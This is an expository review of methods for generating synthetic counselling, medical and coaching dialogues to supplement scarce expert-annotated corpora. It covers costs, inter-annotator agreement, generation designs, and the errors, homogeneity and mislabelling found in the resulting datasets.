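# Synthetic Dialogues for Enlarging Small Expert-Annotated Conversation Datasets: Generation, Expert Correction and Quality Risks

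## Why expert-labelled conversations are scarce and how synthetic ones are used

A synthetic dialogue is a conversation in which a language model wrote at least one side. Developers in counselling, medicine, tutoring and similar fields generate these dialogues because the data they would prefer, expert-annotated corpora, is hard to get. An expert-annotated corpus is a set of conversations in which people trained in the field have labelled the turns or sessions.

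Synthetic dialogues can cost far less than human ones. *Investigating Cost-Efficiency of LLM-Generated Training Data for Conversational Semantic Frame Analysis* (Matta, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using a Japanese corpus of interviews in which a skilled cook explains a recipe. Annotators mark each cooking action in the transcript and link it to its ingredient, tool, time or temperature. Collecting and annotating one dialogue cost about $133, while OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote and labelled one for about $3 at January 2024 prices. A Japanese doctoral student's average annual research grant, roughly $4,000, would cover only 30 of the human dialogues. The $3 excludes what experts had already been paid for the human dialogues used as examples in the model's instructions and for the annotation guidelines behind those instructions.

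The most common reason for making synthetic conversations is to train other models. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also lists simulated patients for counsellors to practise on and benchmarks for grading counselling systems. In medicine, *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) identifies ambulance crews, emergency dispatch and patient handoffs between staff as settings that earlier work has served poorly. To build programming assistants, software companies have a model talk to itself and train another model on the result because, as *APIDA-Chat* (2025) puts it, hiring experts to create new conversations is "slow and expensive".

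### What an expert annotates

One example of expert labelling comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who have mixed feelings about changing a habit such as drinking or smoking. The counsellor tries to draw the reasons for change out of the client instead of supplying them. Researchers and trainers judge a session by coding it, which means giving every turn a label from a fixed list.

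The standard public corpus is AnnoMI. It labels each therapist turn as a question, a reflection, an input (information, advice, options or goal-setting) or something else, and each client turn as change talk, sustain talk (speech in favour of carrying on as before) or neutral. For example, "I hate a night without a buzz" is sustain talk and "Uh huh" is neutral. Some distinctions are subtler. When a client says "At one time I was pretty much anti anything but marijuana", the reply "Marijuana was OK" is a simple reflection because it only repeats what the client said, while "That's where you drew the line" is a complex reflection because it adds a meaning the client had not put into words. The labels distinguish good practice from bad, with therapists reflecting in 28% of their turns in AnnoMI's good sessions and 7% in its poor ones.

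To build the corpus described in *Anno-MI*, Wu, Balloccu and colleagues found 346 demonstration videos of good and bad motivational interviewing on YouTube and Vimeo, got permission to use 119, and paid for professional transcripts. This gave them 133 conversations, 110 of them good and 23 poor. Ten therapists from an international network of motivational interviewing trainers labelled the transcripts. All ten labelled the same seven, so that the team could measure agreement. The team could afford only one expert for each of the other 126, according to the longer account, *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023).

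Demonstrations are not therapy, and the same article reports a survey on how closely they resemble it. Six of the ten annotators answered. Five (83%) agreed or somewhat agreed that the therapists' turns resembled real practice, and four (66%) said the same of the clients' turns. This is weak evidence, especially for the clients' turns, which developers most often want a model to imitate.

The corpus also has few examples for teaching a model how to respond to a client who resists change. Only 539 of AnnoMI's 9,699 utterances are sustain talk, the category for such resistance, and 452 usable moments remained after *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) applied its requirements on annotator agreement and preceding context.

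### Why there are so few

Privacy is the first reason expert-labelled conversations are scarce. Real counselling transcripts contain things people tell nobody else, so most collections stay closed. AnnoMI's builders used videos for this reason. *Eliciting Motivational Interviewing Skill Codes in Psychotherapy with LLMs* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2024) used 80 real sessions in Dutch with 18 clients. The therapists transcribed their own sessions, removed names and addresses, and gave each turn every code that applied from a set of 26. Older collections can also become unavailable, as happened, according to Sun and colleagues, to the one described in *Building a motivational interviewing dataset* (Pérez-Rosas, Mihalcea and colleagues), which had 22,719 coded counsellor utterances from 277 sessions and was much larger than AnnoMI.

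Conversations can also be hard to record in the first place, before the question of releasing them arises. Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Building Scaffolding Dialogue Data with LLM-Simulated Novices*, wanted to record experienced teaching coaches advising new university instructors. They managed only four sessions in two months because of scheduling, privacy and the worry that a microphone would stop people from admitting their difficulties. Professionals can be reluctant too. In *A cross-sectional online survey on oncologists’ attitudes*, 52 of 94 oncologists said they would not want to offer patients recordings of their consultations. *Process and outcome of outpatient psychotherapies under clinically representative conditions in Austria* describes 22 workshops held to recruit therapists, where concerns about confidentiality and harm to the therapeutic relationship came up repeatedly.

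*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites a large evaluation at Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused an AI tool that records visits to draft notes, provided that clinics notified them in a standard way. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) found mental health staff at the same provider who objected to the tool or declined to use it, partly because managers would not explain how the company stores the recordings. Patients may well be more willing than clinicians. But the refusal figure covers only permission for a tool to draft notes, which is a much smaller permission than letting a stranger publish the transcript.

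Expert labelling is also labour-intensive. *Rate My Therapist* cites one estimate that coding 20 minutes of motivational interviewing takes about 85 minutes, including training time, and another of 90–120 minutes. Chen and colleagues paid their coaches $50 an hour. At that rate, 85 minutes of coding costs about $71 for a single 20-minute excerpt, before anyone checks it. The cost per session doesn't fall much with volume, because trained coders graduate or quit and their replacements need training. Clinicians are scarcer still. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* reports that recruiting them was very hard because of their workload, even though the task involved short notes rather than conversations.

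Much of the training goes into getting coders to agree. *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing* reports that the manual for one common coding scheme asks for more than 40 hours of initial training and probably weekly group sessions after that. In *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion*, two research assistants trained for about 80 hours over eight weeks before they coded 43 sessions. Some cases are hard to label even after training. In *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, eight trained counselling students labelled 200 cases, and the researchers discarded 19 because their labels were ambiguous or inconsistent. It also matters who the experts were when judging a corpus, but the review *Natural language processing for mental health interventions* found that only 20 of the studies it covered gave any information on how raters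 were trained or chosen.

### Measuring agreement

Raw percentages flatter annotators, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Zero means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

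Suppose two experts read the same 100 client turns and mark the ones that contain change talk. Both mark 20 turns, both leave 60 unmarked, and each marks 10 that the other doesn't, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. Each expert marked 30 turns. If they marked turns independently at random at that rate, both would mark a turn with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and neither would mark it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

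The correction for chance agreement lowers kappa more when a label is rare. If each expert marks only ten of 100 turns as sustain talk, and they have five of those in common, they agree on 90 turns. But p_e is now 0.82, so kappa drops to 0.44.

AnnoMI's ten annotators scored 0.74 on therapist behaviour and 0.47 on client talk using Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate substantial agreement and those from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement. So trained specialists often disagree about whether a client is leaning towards change. Since 126 of the transcripts have only one coder each, the dataset doesn't show where a second expert would have disagreed in those.

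Kappa is also used to check machine labels, which a model assigns instead of a person. Gong and colleagues had three models from different companies label the emotion in 705 client turns, and kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.62 to 0.68. This agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because models trained on similar text could share a mistake that only a comparison with experts would catch.

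### From a few conversations to a trained model

Fine-tuning trains a general language model further on examples of the behaviour a developer wants, called the training set. The developer then measures the result on a separate test set. For synthetic data, the most informative test set is held-out real conversations, meaning human ones that played no part in generation or training. This separation is easy to break, because a real conversation used as an example for generating synthetic ones leaves traces in all of them and is no longer a fair test.

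Chen and colleagues could not record real coaching, so they had 18 experts advise simulated novices, which GPT-4 played from written profiles. The resulting 123 dialogues became the seed data, the small set of real or expert-made conversations from which a model generates more. The researchers then used few-shot prompting, which means giving a model a few worked examples. They put three seed dialogues at a time into a model's instructions and asked for a new one that opened with a different question. They ended with 1,415 dialogues, split them into 9,271 single-turn training examples, and fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 2, in about an hour and a half.

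### Who writes and who labels

Either a person or a model can write the text, and either can label it. Matta and colleagues cut their interviews into sessions of about ten utterances, roughly 15 to a full dialogue, and dividing their totals by the number of sessions gives these approximate prices:

| Text by | Labels by | Text | Labels | Total per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | $4.35 | $4.35 | $8.70 |
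| People | Model | $4.35 | $0.13 | $4.50 |
| Model | People | $0.07 | $4.35 | $4.40 |
| Model | Model | $0.07 | $0.13 | $0.20 |

The third row is a sum of their other figures, because they never built that combination. They considered human annotation "too precious" to use on lower-quality model text. This is sensible for cooking interviews, since thousands of human sessions were available to label, and they went on to test how to split a fixed budget between human and machine-made data. The argument is weaker in counselling, where developers cannot obtain or publish the transcripts themselves. Synthetic text that experts have labelled or corrected may be the only expert-labelled text those developers can release.

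Some datasets fall between the rows of the table. Chen and colleagues' dialogues are half human. Experts are paid $50 an hour and spend 5 to 20 minutes on each dialogue, so each one costs roughly $4 to $17 in expert pay. PsyDial, a Chinese corpus that Gong and colleagues class as semi-real, keeps the words of real counsellors and uses a model to rewrite the clients' side.

Label-first generation removes the labelling step. Stolte and Fetzer (2026), in *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, start from a filled-in medical form for a consultation about sexually transmitted infections and have a model write a German conversation that would produce that form. Generating the text of a conversation, about 40 turns on average, costs less than one cent. The labels are correct as long as the model wrote what the form says.

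The practice of fixing the answers first predates the use of large language models to write dialogues. Stolte and Fetzer recount that in 2018 Shah and colleagues had two programs play out a dialogue as a bare outline and paid crowdworkers to turn it into natural sentences. In 2020 the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset applied the method to more than 16,000 conversations in 16 domains. Rules and templates decided what happened in these dialogues, and people supplied only the wording. From about 2022 few-shot prompting of large models took over, at first mostly to label existing text cheaply and then to write whole conversations. Outlines have since returned in systems such as *APIDA-Chat*, which uses a rule-based planner from 2021 to decide each move in a conversation and a language model, instead of crowdworkers, to write the sentences.

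Synthetic conversations are easy to generate but can still make a bad corpus, mainly through errors, homogeneity and drift. An error is a statement that is false or contrary to the field's practice, or a label that does not fit its turn. Homogeneity means that the synthetic conversations resemble one another more than real ones do. Stolte and Fetzer found that simply asking a model for a realistic consultation yields small variations on a single conversation. Drift is a gradual departure from the starting point, for example when a simulated client slips out of character over a long session, some labels become more common than in real conversations, or models trained repeatedly on model output lose the rare cases.

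## Ways to generate the conversations

The builder of a synthetic corpus first decides who writes each side of the conversation. A model can write both sides, in a single output or turn by turn. An expert can talk to a simulated client, a language model playing the patient, help-seeker, student or customer. A model can also rewrite one side of a real conversation. The builder then chooses what source material to give the model, and whether to set the labels before generating the text or add them afterwards.

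### One model or two

In one-pass generation, one model writes both sides of the whole conversation in a single output. Gong and colleagues produced crisis-line chats this way. Their prompt asks for 60 to 80 messages with an opening, a long exploration and a gradual close, and it caps the client's messages at 160 characters. Much of the prompt deals with length, because without an explicit structure the model often stopped too soon or ran on far too long. It rules out any conclusion before message 60 and includes a reminder that the conversation is only halfway through at message 30.

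In two-agent generation, two separately prompted models write the two sides of the conversation. Each model reads the conversation so far and adds one message. In Gong and colleagues' version, only the client's prompt contains the client's problem, so the counsellor has to find it out by asking. The prompt also tells the client to be reluctant at first, doubt suggestions and show little insight into their own patterns.

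In this arrangement, Gong and colleagues' simulated client sometimes began to talk like the counsellor after several turns, a form of role drift. Their paired models also often missed natural stopping points and continued until the turn limit. Builders usually handle this second problem with a rule. SimPsyDial, a Chinese two-agent corpus in Gong and colleagues' comparison, ends a conversation after 50 turns or when the counsellor uses a phrase from a list of farewells. *Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) let the therapist model signal the end but ignored the signal before turn 15.

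Two-agent generation also takes more computing, because the models must read the whole conversation so far to write each new message. If a conversation has n messages of L tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), the models together read about L × n(n − 1)/2 tokens. For 40 messages of 30 tokens, that is 23,400 tokens read to write 1,200. This still costs little compared with an expert's hourly rate, but the number of tokens read grows with the square of the conversation's length. Vu and colleagues ran open models on their own machines and needed about three minutes for a typical 15-turn conversation, or roughly four and a half days for 2,090 conversations.

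The evidence on whether one-pass or two-agent generation gives better text is mixed. *Cactus* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the two before building a corpus of 31,577 counselling dialogues, and its human judges found the one-pass versions more natural and better constructed. *DiaCBT* (2025) then adopted one-pass generation because of that comparison. *ODRA* (Rodriguez-Juan, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) sees weaknesses in both methods for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps clients identify and change unhelpful thoughts and moves through set stages. It argues that one-pass generation keeps to the stages but can't model a live exchange, while two-agent generation flows better but loses track of the stages. It also finds clients too compliant under both.

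These findings are compatible if the judges and the builders wanted different things. Readers may well prefer a tidy script, but it can still be a poor record of how counselling goes. *Empath* (2026) compared both kinds of synthetic chat with real crisis-line conversations and found that, with either method, distress often followed a different path from the real one. One-pass text also calls for caution because the same model writes the counsellor's question and the client's answer, so the question may be there only to set up an answer the model was going to write anyway.

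### The same case under both methods

An invented example shows the difference. The seed case is a warehouse worker of 34 who drinks five beers most nights and whose partner has asked him to cut down. A one-pass prompt could read:

> Write a complete 40-message text conversation between a counsellor and the client described below. The client is unsure about changing. The counsellor uses open questions and reflections and gives no advice in the first half. Client: [the case].

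Two-agent generation needs a prompt for each side. The client's could read:

> You are the person described below, texting a counsellor. Reply to the last message in one or two short sentences. You did not want to come. Description: [the case]. Conversation so far: [all messages].

The counsellor's prompt leaves the case out:

> You are a counsellor. Reply to the last message in one or two short sentences and ask at most one question. Conversation so far: [all messages].

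A one-pass prompt tends to produce dialogue like this invented six-turn excerpt. The client says, "My partner thinks I drink too much. It's about five beers a night, and I think I use it to switch off after the warehouse." The counsellor reflects, "So the beer tells you the working day is over." The client answers, "Exactly. I've never really found another way to relax." The counsellor asks, "What else has helped you relax in the past?" The client says, "I used to run. Maybe I could do that on weekdays." The counsellor replies, "Part of you already knows what might work."

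The invented two-agent excerpt starts from the same case. The client writes, "my partner made me text you. not sure what to say tbh". The counsellor replies, "That's all right. What happened before they asked you to?" The client writes, "they counted the cans". The counsellor replies, "That sounds uncomfortable. How did you take it?" The client writes, "badly. it's only beer". The counsellor replies, "It feels like a lot of fuss over something ordinary."

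In the one-pass excerpt, the client recites most of the case file in his first message and reaches a plan by his third. The conversation would be easy to label, but a model trained on it would learn that one good question produces a solution. In the two-agent excerpt, the counsellor still doesn't know how much the client drinks or what he does for work. That is closer to how a real session opens, but the conversation has made little progress after six turns and could continue that way until it reaches a turn limit.

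Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues tried to get the advantages of both. They kept separate models for therapist and patient and added a controller that moves the therapist through five stages, from an opening to homework and a close. They also gave the patient a resistance score r between 0 (fully cooperative) and 1 (highly resistant), which changes with each therapist turn:

r_next = r + Δ − 0.15 × (r − r_base)

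Δ is the patient model's estimate of how much the therapist's last message changed its resistance, limited to between −0.10 and +0.15. The last term pulls the score back towards r_base, the patient's starting level. A patient with a negative attitude starts at 0.83. If Δ is −0.10 after every therapist message, the score falls to 0.73, then to 0.645, and after nine messages it is below 0.33, where the patient counts as cooperative. The score determines which instructions the patient model receives, so a patient with a negative attitude can't become cooperative in one reply.

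Licensed psychologists preferred the resulting sessions on 12 of 13 clinical measures, but automated scores for the therapist fell when patients resisted. On a six-point item for the therapist's strategy, the sessions averaged 4.09 with resistance switched on and 5.36 with it switched off. Lee and colleagues discarded dialogues that averaged below 5 on items from the same scale, and a filter like that is likely to remove many of the sessions with difficult clients.

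### Keeping one side human

When an expert talks to a simulated client, every expert turn in the corpus is real professional work, and no real client's privacy is at risk. In MathDial, an early dataset of this kind, human teachers tutor simulated students on mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues credit it with step-by-step reasoning but consider it a poor model for coaching, where there is often no single right answer. The drawbacks of using simulated clients are that each conversation takes expert time and the expert can only respond to what the client brings up.

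The opposite approach starts from real sessions and replaces the client. Qiu and Lan (2025) built *PsyDial* from 2,382 real text-counselling sessions on a Chinese platform, but could not publish the clients' messages. For each session, they searched a public collection of help-seeking posts for the three most similar to what the client wrote. They then blanked out every client message, and two expert counsellors changed names and ages in the counsellor's messages. GPT-4o filled in the blanks three times, each time using a different one of the three posts as the new client's story, which gave three versions of the corpus.

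The new conversations weren't always coherent, because the counsellors were replying to things the clients no longer said. Qiu and Lan therefore had a model reword the counsellors' messages in the version they released as PsyDial. It preserves when the real counsellors intervened and what kind of move they made, but not their exact wording.

They fine-tuned a model on each version and tested it on 101 dialogues from counselling textbooks, with GPT-4o scoring the replies from 1 to 5. Replacing only the clients made the data less useful. The three models trained on those versions scored between 3.20 and 3.22 overall, compared with 3.38 for the model trained on the real sessions. The model trained on the version that was also reworded scored 3.55.

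Some of that gain may come from longer replies. Qiu and Lan found that model judges favour them, and the rewording had lengthened the average counsellor message from about 24 characters to 31. The clients' vocabulary also shrank, from 41,231 distinct words to 21,723. Experts compared 500 sampled pairs of original and rebuilt sessions and found none of the original clients' private information in the rebuilt ones. But only developers who already have access to real sessions can use this method.

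### What the text is grounded in

A model given only a general request produces variations on a single conversation, so dataset builders base the generated text on specific material. The options differ in cost, in how much detail they provide about the client, and in how tightly they control the course of the conversation.

A few seed dialogues convey an expert's manner better than a description can. For *PsyDT* (2024), a professional counsellor held 12 real sessions on 12 topics at a total cost of $2,000, or about $167 each, then checked the records and removed sensitive details. *PsyDT* used these sessions as examples for a model that expanded single question-and-answer exchanges into full conversations, aiming to reproduce the counsellor's style. Relying on one counsellor would be a fault in a general-purpose corpus, since every synthetic counsellor would resemble the same person.

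Personas and short problem descriptions are much cheaper and need not involve real clients. *PSY-STEP* (2026) starts from crowdsourced descriptions that identify nobody. Lee and colleagues used crowdsourced personas, each paired with a negative thought and the type of distorted thinking behind it. When they gave this material to a model directly, the simulated clients repeated it too openly. One said "It might be labeling", the technical name for its own thinking error. They therefore had a model turn the material into an intake form with a name, an age and a reason for seeking help. They also assigned each client a positive, neutral or negative attitude.

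The least grounded conversations start from a single opening message. *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took the first message and the topic from real chats between people and chatbots and had two models continue the conversation. The conversations became less convincing as the turn limit rose from 6 to 12. One likely reason is that an opening message gives little indication of what the person would say next, so later turns depend on the model's habits.

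Case files contain more information. PsychEval, another corpus in Gong and colleagues' comparison, uses 369 case reports from Chinese psychology journals. A model converts each report into a patient profile, a plan for 6 to 10 sessions and a set of verbatim excerpts that show how the patient talks. *CPsyCoun* (2024) reconstructs dialogues from counselling reports that have been cleaned by rules, rewritten by hand and proofread. It warns that a technique used at the wrong moment can do harm. Reports offer little guidance on timing, because they tend to record which techniques a counsellor used but seldom the turn at which each was used.

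Vu and colleagues grounded their dialogues in questionnaire results and background data from 2,090 real people with and without major depression. Because the terms of access ruled out sending the data to an outside company, they ran open models themselves. They also generated a second set of dialogues without the questionnaires, and two psychotherapists rated samples from both sets without knowing which was which. The questionnaires improved the therapist's side for six of the seven models but hardly changed the client's side. The main rating covered only five dialogues per model, so small differences are unreliable, but a real depression score alone seems to do little to make a simulated client more lifelike.

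A treatment plan gives the conversation direction. Lee and colleagues had a model choose three CBT techniques for each client and write a plan around them. In a test with GPT-3.5 as the counsellor, this kind of planning raised the average score for strategy from 4.07 to 4.62 out of 6. But GPT-4o overused one technique, questioning the evidence for a thought. It picked this almost half the time across 150 cases, while human experts spread their choices more evenly. The plan also includes the healthier thought that the client should end up with, so the model has the intended outcome before the client has said anything. Some plans are more detailed. *CounselTraj* (2026), for example, lays out a sequence of moves such as open questions, reflections and resistance.

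### Labels before or after the text

Researchers usually generate the conversation first and then have an expert or a model label it. The labels then describe what the text contains, and experts can apply whatever coding scheme their field uses. The drawback is the expert time this takes or, if a model does the labeling, the errors it makes.

Some generators produce a kind of label as they write the conversation. In PsychEval, the model notes the patient's state, the selected skill and its strategy before writing each counsellor turn. Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues generate similar notes for both speakers, and their 150 released sessions contain 18,496 of them. These notes describe a plan, and the turn the model then writes may not follow it.

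In label-first generation, the labels fixed in advance can describe how a speaker behaves as well as what a medical form contains. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMAX*, argue that earlier synthetic medical dialogues, such as those that NoteChat builds from clinical notes, aim mainly at agreement with the record and give little control over how the clinician behaves. They wanted test material for software that grades clinicians' communication, and for that they needed conversations with a known level of, say, warmth. Their procedure runs as follows:

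1. Choose the setting. This covers the specialty (obstetrics, orthopaedics or rheumatology), the stage of care and a situation such as a playground injury, along with each speaker's age, gender and accent.
2. Set the behavioural targets from one of two codebooks. The first rates attentiveness, concern, flow, warmth and respect from 1 to 5, and the targets are always 1, 3 or 5. The second counts empathic responses, open-ended questions and reflective statements, with targets of 1–2, 3–4 or 5–7.
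3. Have a model fill in a form with the patient's complaint and medical history, then write a profile of the clinician and one of the patient.
4. Put the form, the profiles and the codebook's definitions of the targets into one prompt. It asks for a dialogue in five stages, from greeting to summary, with some natural hesitations.
5. Convert the text to speech in two voices, make a second version with background noise, and store everything with the targets as its labels.

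This gave 3,388 dialogues, averaging 27 turns and five minutes. The builder can make as many examples of rare behaviour as needed, such as a clinician being cold and inattentive, without waiting for it to appear in a recording.

The stored labels are right only if the model followed its instructions. Bao and colleagues checked this indirectly, by running the dialogues through an automatic coding system. The system generally found more of the countable behaviours as the target rose, but its scores for the five overall ratings didn't rise clearly with the target. Either the model failed to write warmer clinicians when told to, or the coding system couldn't recognise them, and without human coding nobody can tell which. Anyone using this method should have experts code a sample, and should trust the counts more than the ratings.

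In step 3, the prompt for the patient's profile also contains the clinician's targets, so the model may write more difficult patients for colder clinicians, or the reverse. A grading system could then score well by relying on the patient's side of the dialogue. Two medical students rated the realism of 40 dialogues and gave a median of 3 out of 5, which the rating guide describes as medically correct but rigid. The median for orthopaedics, which supplies 61% of the corpus, was 2.5.

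### SimInstruct from start to finish

Chen and colleagues' coaching project, which they call SimInstruct, combines human experts, simulated novices and expansion from seed dialogues.

Each simulated novice began as a random profile with a name, a discipline, a course level, some teaching experience, a high or low setting on four personality traits, and one of 40 teaching problems from an expert's list. GPT-4 checked the profiles for contradictions, such as a law professor teaching in a laboratory. It then wrote an opening question that had to present a real dilemma in plain language. Two experts reviewed 30 of these profiles, and the team revised the generator in response.

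The 18 experts worked on their own schedules over two weeks. They could skip a scenario or delete a conversation that seemed unrealistic, and they decided when a conversation was finished. Their pay for all 123 dialogues would have been about $510 to $2,050. The experts wrote only 37% of the text (38,444 words), and the simulated novices produced the other 65,004 words.

Chen and colleagues tested whether four personality traits in the novice affected how much the experts wrote. Experts wrote about 87 more words per dialogue with extroverted novices (p = 0.03), and the other three traits made no detectable difference. The study did not correct for the number of tests. A standard correction would require p below 0.0125, so the extroversion result could be chance. If it is real, builders could get more expert text by simulating talkative clients, but the corpus would then contain too few quiet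 clients.

GPT-4o mini expanded the set of 123 seed dialogues, with three of them in each prompt. There are 302,621 possible combinations of three, so the prompts rarely repeat, but all the seeds come from the same 18 coaches. The only filter Chen and colleagues report removed dialogues in the wrong format. More than 1,200 of the final 1,415 dialogues contain no human turn, and any errors in their content would have gone into training.

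Two raters then compared the fine-tuned Llama 2 model with GPT-4o on 220 generated dialogues, without knowing which model had written which. They scored the coaching from 1 to 3:

| What the raters judged | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the novice to reflect | 2.67 | 1.76 |
| Clarity | 2.62 | 2.12 |
| Supportive tone | 2.62 | 2.00 |
| Suitable validation | 2.59 | 1.92 |

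Llama 2, a small, old model, beat the much larger GPT-4o on every measure, with the widest gap on the skill that matters most in coaching. Agreement between the raters was substantial for Llama 2 (a kappa of 0.65) and moderate for GPT-4o (0.53). The experiment can't show whether expanding the dataset helped. Chen and colleagues didn't train a model on the 123 expert dialogues alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from those dialogues.

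The comparison with real coaching rests on less data, because the team had recorded only four sessions. Raters gave the real sessions the top score of 3 on every criterion, while the simulated dialogues averaged 2.80. The simulated novices were often too direct. They brought problems that a single suggestion could solve, and sometimes left out context a coach would need. Although their prompt described rejecting one to four suggestions as normal, they accepted the advice they got. The experts found them easier to coach and less authentic than real people. The dialogues therefore give a model trained on them very few examples of how a good coach responds when a novice rejects advice.

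## Errors in the content and labels of synthetic dialogues

A synthetic dialogue can go wrong in three ways, which have different causes and need different checks. In the earlier example, the warehouse worker drinks five beers most nights and his partner wants him to cut down, according to his case file. If the client in the dialogue drinks two beers or never mentions a partner, the text contradicts its source or leaves part of it out. If the builder asked for a client who resists change and the client agrees to a plan by his third message, the text doesn't match its label. If he writes "it's only beer" and a labelling model marks the turn as neutral instead of sustain talk, the text is fine but the machine label is wrong.

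Reviewers can find source errors by comparing the dialogue with the case file, and a program can do part of this comparison. Label errors are harder to find because the reviewer must know the field's categories well enough to judge which label fits the text.

### Facts that go missing or appear from nowhere

Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *EMSDialog*, turned 4,417 reports from an American ambulance agency into conversations among medics, patients and bystanders. Each conversation is labeled with the diagnosis from its report, one of 43 diagnoses in the dataset.

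A rule-based extractor first lists the medical facts in a report, such as symptoms, drugs and vital signs. One model plans the conversation topic by topic and cites the part of the report behind each topic. A second model writes the dialogue, and a third edits it to sound natural, for example by having a combative patient shout instead of having a medic call him combative. After each step, a checker runs the extractor on the new text and compares the result with the report's list. Facts found only in the report count as missing, and facts found only in the new text count as invented. The planning and writing models revise until the checker finds neither, which took 4.3 rounds on average.

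Ge and colleagues then annotated 43 cases by hand, one for each diagnosis, to see where errors came from. In the table, precision is the share of a component's output that was correct, and recall is the share of the required content that the component found or included.

| Component | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor, listing the facts in a text | 74% | 62% |
| Generator, planning a dialogue in one pass | 98% | 72% |
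| Checker, spotting invented facts | 82% | 86% |
| Checker, spotting missing facts | 84% | 85% |

The generator rarely invents facts, but it often omits ones it was given. In this test, its plans left out 28% of the facts on a hand-checked list.

The checker is probably less reliable than its scores suggest. Ge and colleagues tested it by planting errors in lists the extractor had already produced, so the test included none of the facts the extractor misses. If the extractor finds 62% of the facts in a report and the checker catches 85% of the omissions among those facts, the checker catches only about 53% of all omissions. The extractor also lists things that aren't medical facts, and the checker then requires the dialogue to include them.

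The finished dialogues kept 83% of the report's facts, and the report supported 91% of the facts in the dialogues. This was the best result of the six methods compared. A plain request to turn the report into a dialogue scored 65% and 68%, respectively.

A separate model checked the style of the dialogues against rules written by an emergency medicine expert, and 77% of its complaints were justified. More than half of the unjustified complaints were about something the rules allowed, and about one in six cited a rule that didn't exist. The editing model receives these complaints as instructions to change text that was already acceptable.

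Simulated counselling clients tend to invent facts. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 83 smokers from profiles of real people. As judged by a model, 55% of the simulated clients' turns introduced a fact that wasn't in the profile. The figure was 47% when a program released the profile's details gradually, as the counsellor asked for them. For the real smokers it was 7%, but this was likely to be low because the profiles came from their conversations. Some invention is unavoidable, since a short profile can't cover everything a counsellor might ask. It becomes an error when it contradicts the profile or changes which label fits the conversation.

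Checking facts one by one also misses errors in how they fit together. In an example from *Dialogue is Better Than Monologue* (2025), a model turned a medical text into a conversation in which the doctor tells the patient, "Unfortunately, you passed away three months after the onset of the right-shoulder swelling." The dialogue passed a completeness check because it contained every fact in the source. When 20 specialists reviewed 500 of these dialogues, they rated 76% as complete and clinically coherent.

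### Dialogues that don't match their label

A mismatch between a dialogue and its label can come from the model that wrote the text or from whatever assigned the label. Both happened in the simulated phone scams of *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (Lochstampfor and Roy, 2026). Smishing is fraud by text message, though these conversations simulate phone calls. One model played a scammer and another played a victim aged 65 to 85. The victim's instructions included a target outcome, such as paying or refusing, which steered the conversation but didn't guarantee how it ended. A rule-based program then gave each of the 3,201 finished conversations one of five outcome labels.

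When Lochstampfor and Roy audited those labels with better rules, they confirmed only 40.3%, changed 49.8% and skipped 9.9% because the rules gave no confident answer. The errors came mainly from the original labelling program, which counted "I don't have my credit card right now" as agreement to pay. It could also record that a cautious victim had detected the fraud because they used the word "scam", even if they were still engaging with the caller. The improved rules account for negation and give more weight to the end of the call. But 84% of the corrections were only medium-confidence, and the manual check covered just 28 conversations, in which the new labels matched human judgement more than 90% of the time.

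For the second version, described in *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection*, Lochstampfor and Roy (2026) generated 10,985 conversations and tied some outcomes to particular characters. A victim called Carol was always instructed to reject the caller quickly, and one called George was instructed to recognise the scam. This time, 439 labels, or 3.9%, were corrected in the audit.

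That figure for the dataset's error rate is provisional. The audit used the developers' own rules, so it could find only the kinds of mistake those rules describe. When the developers widened the rules, the audit produced 5,734 further findings, which they deferred until someone can separate real mismatches from false alarms. If every one of these findings were real and concerned a different conversation, more than half of the dataset would be mislabelled, but if all of them were false alarms, the rate would stay near 4%.

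Some of the text also belonged to the wrong category. In 1,060 conversations labelled as government, Medicare or kidnapping scams, the caller used an opening such as "Hi Grandma", which comes from a different scam where the caller poses as a grandchild. The developers documented these conversations and left them in. They traced other problems to software faults, one of which had stopped revised prompts from loading while they built the first version, so the revisions had no effect.

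Prompts could also make an error more common. In the fake kidnapping calls, the scammer's model also had to speak for a hostage, and it often wrote everyone's lines in a single turn. To stop it from marking the hostage's speech in the wrong format, the developers added examples of the forbidden format to the prompt, but the share of scammer turns containing it rose from about 15% to about 40%. Giving the hostage a separate model cut the share of kidnapping calls that an automatic scan flagged for such faults from 67.1% to 46.7%. Cleaning up the text afterwards reduced it only to 46.5%.

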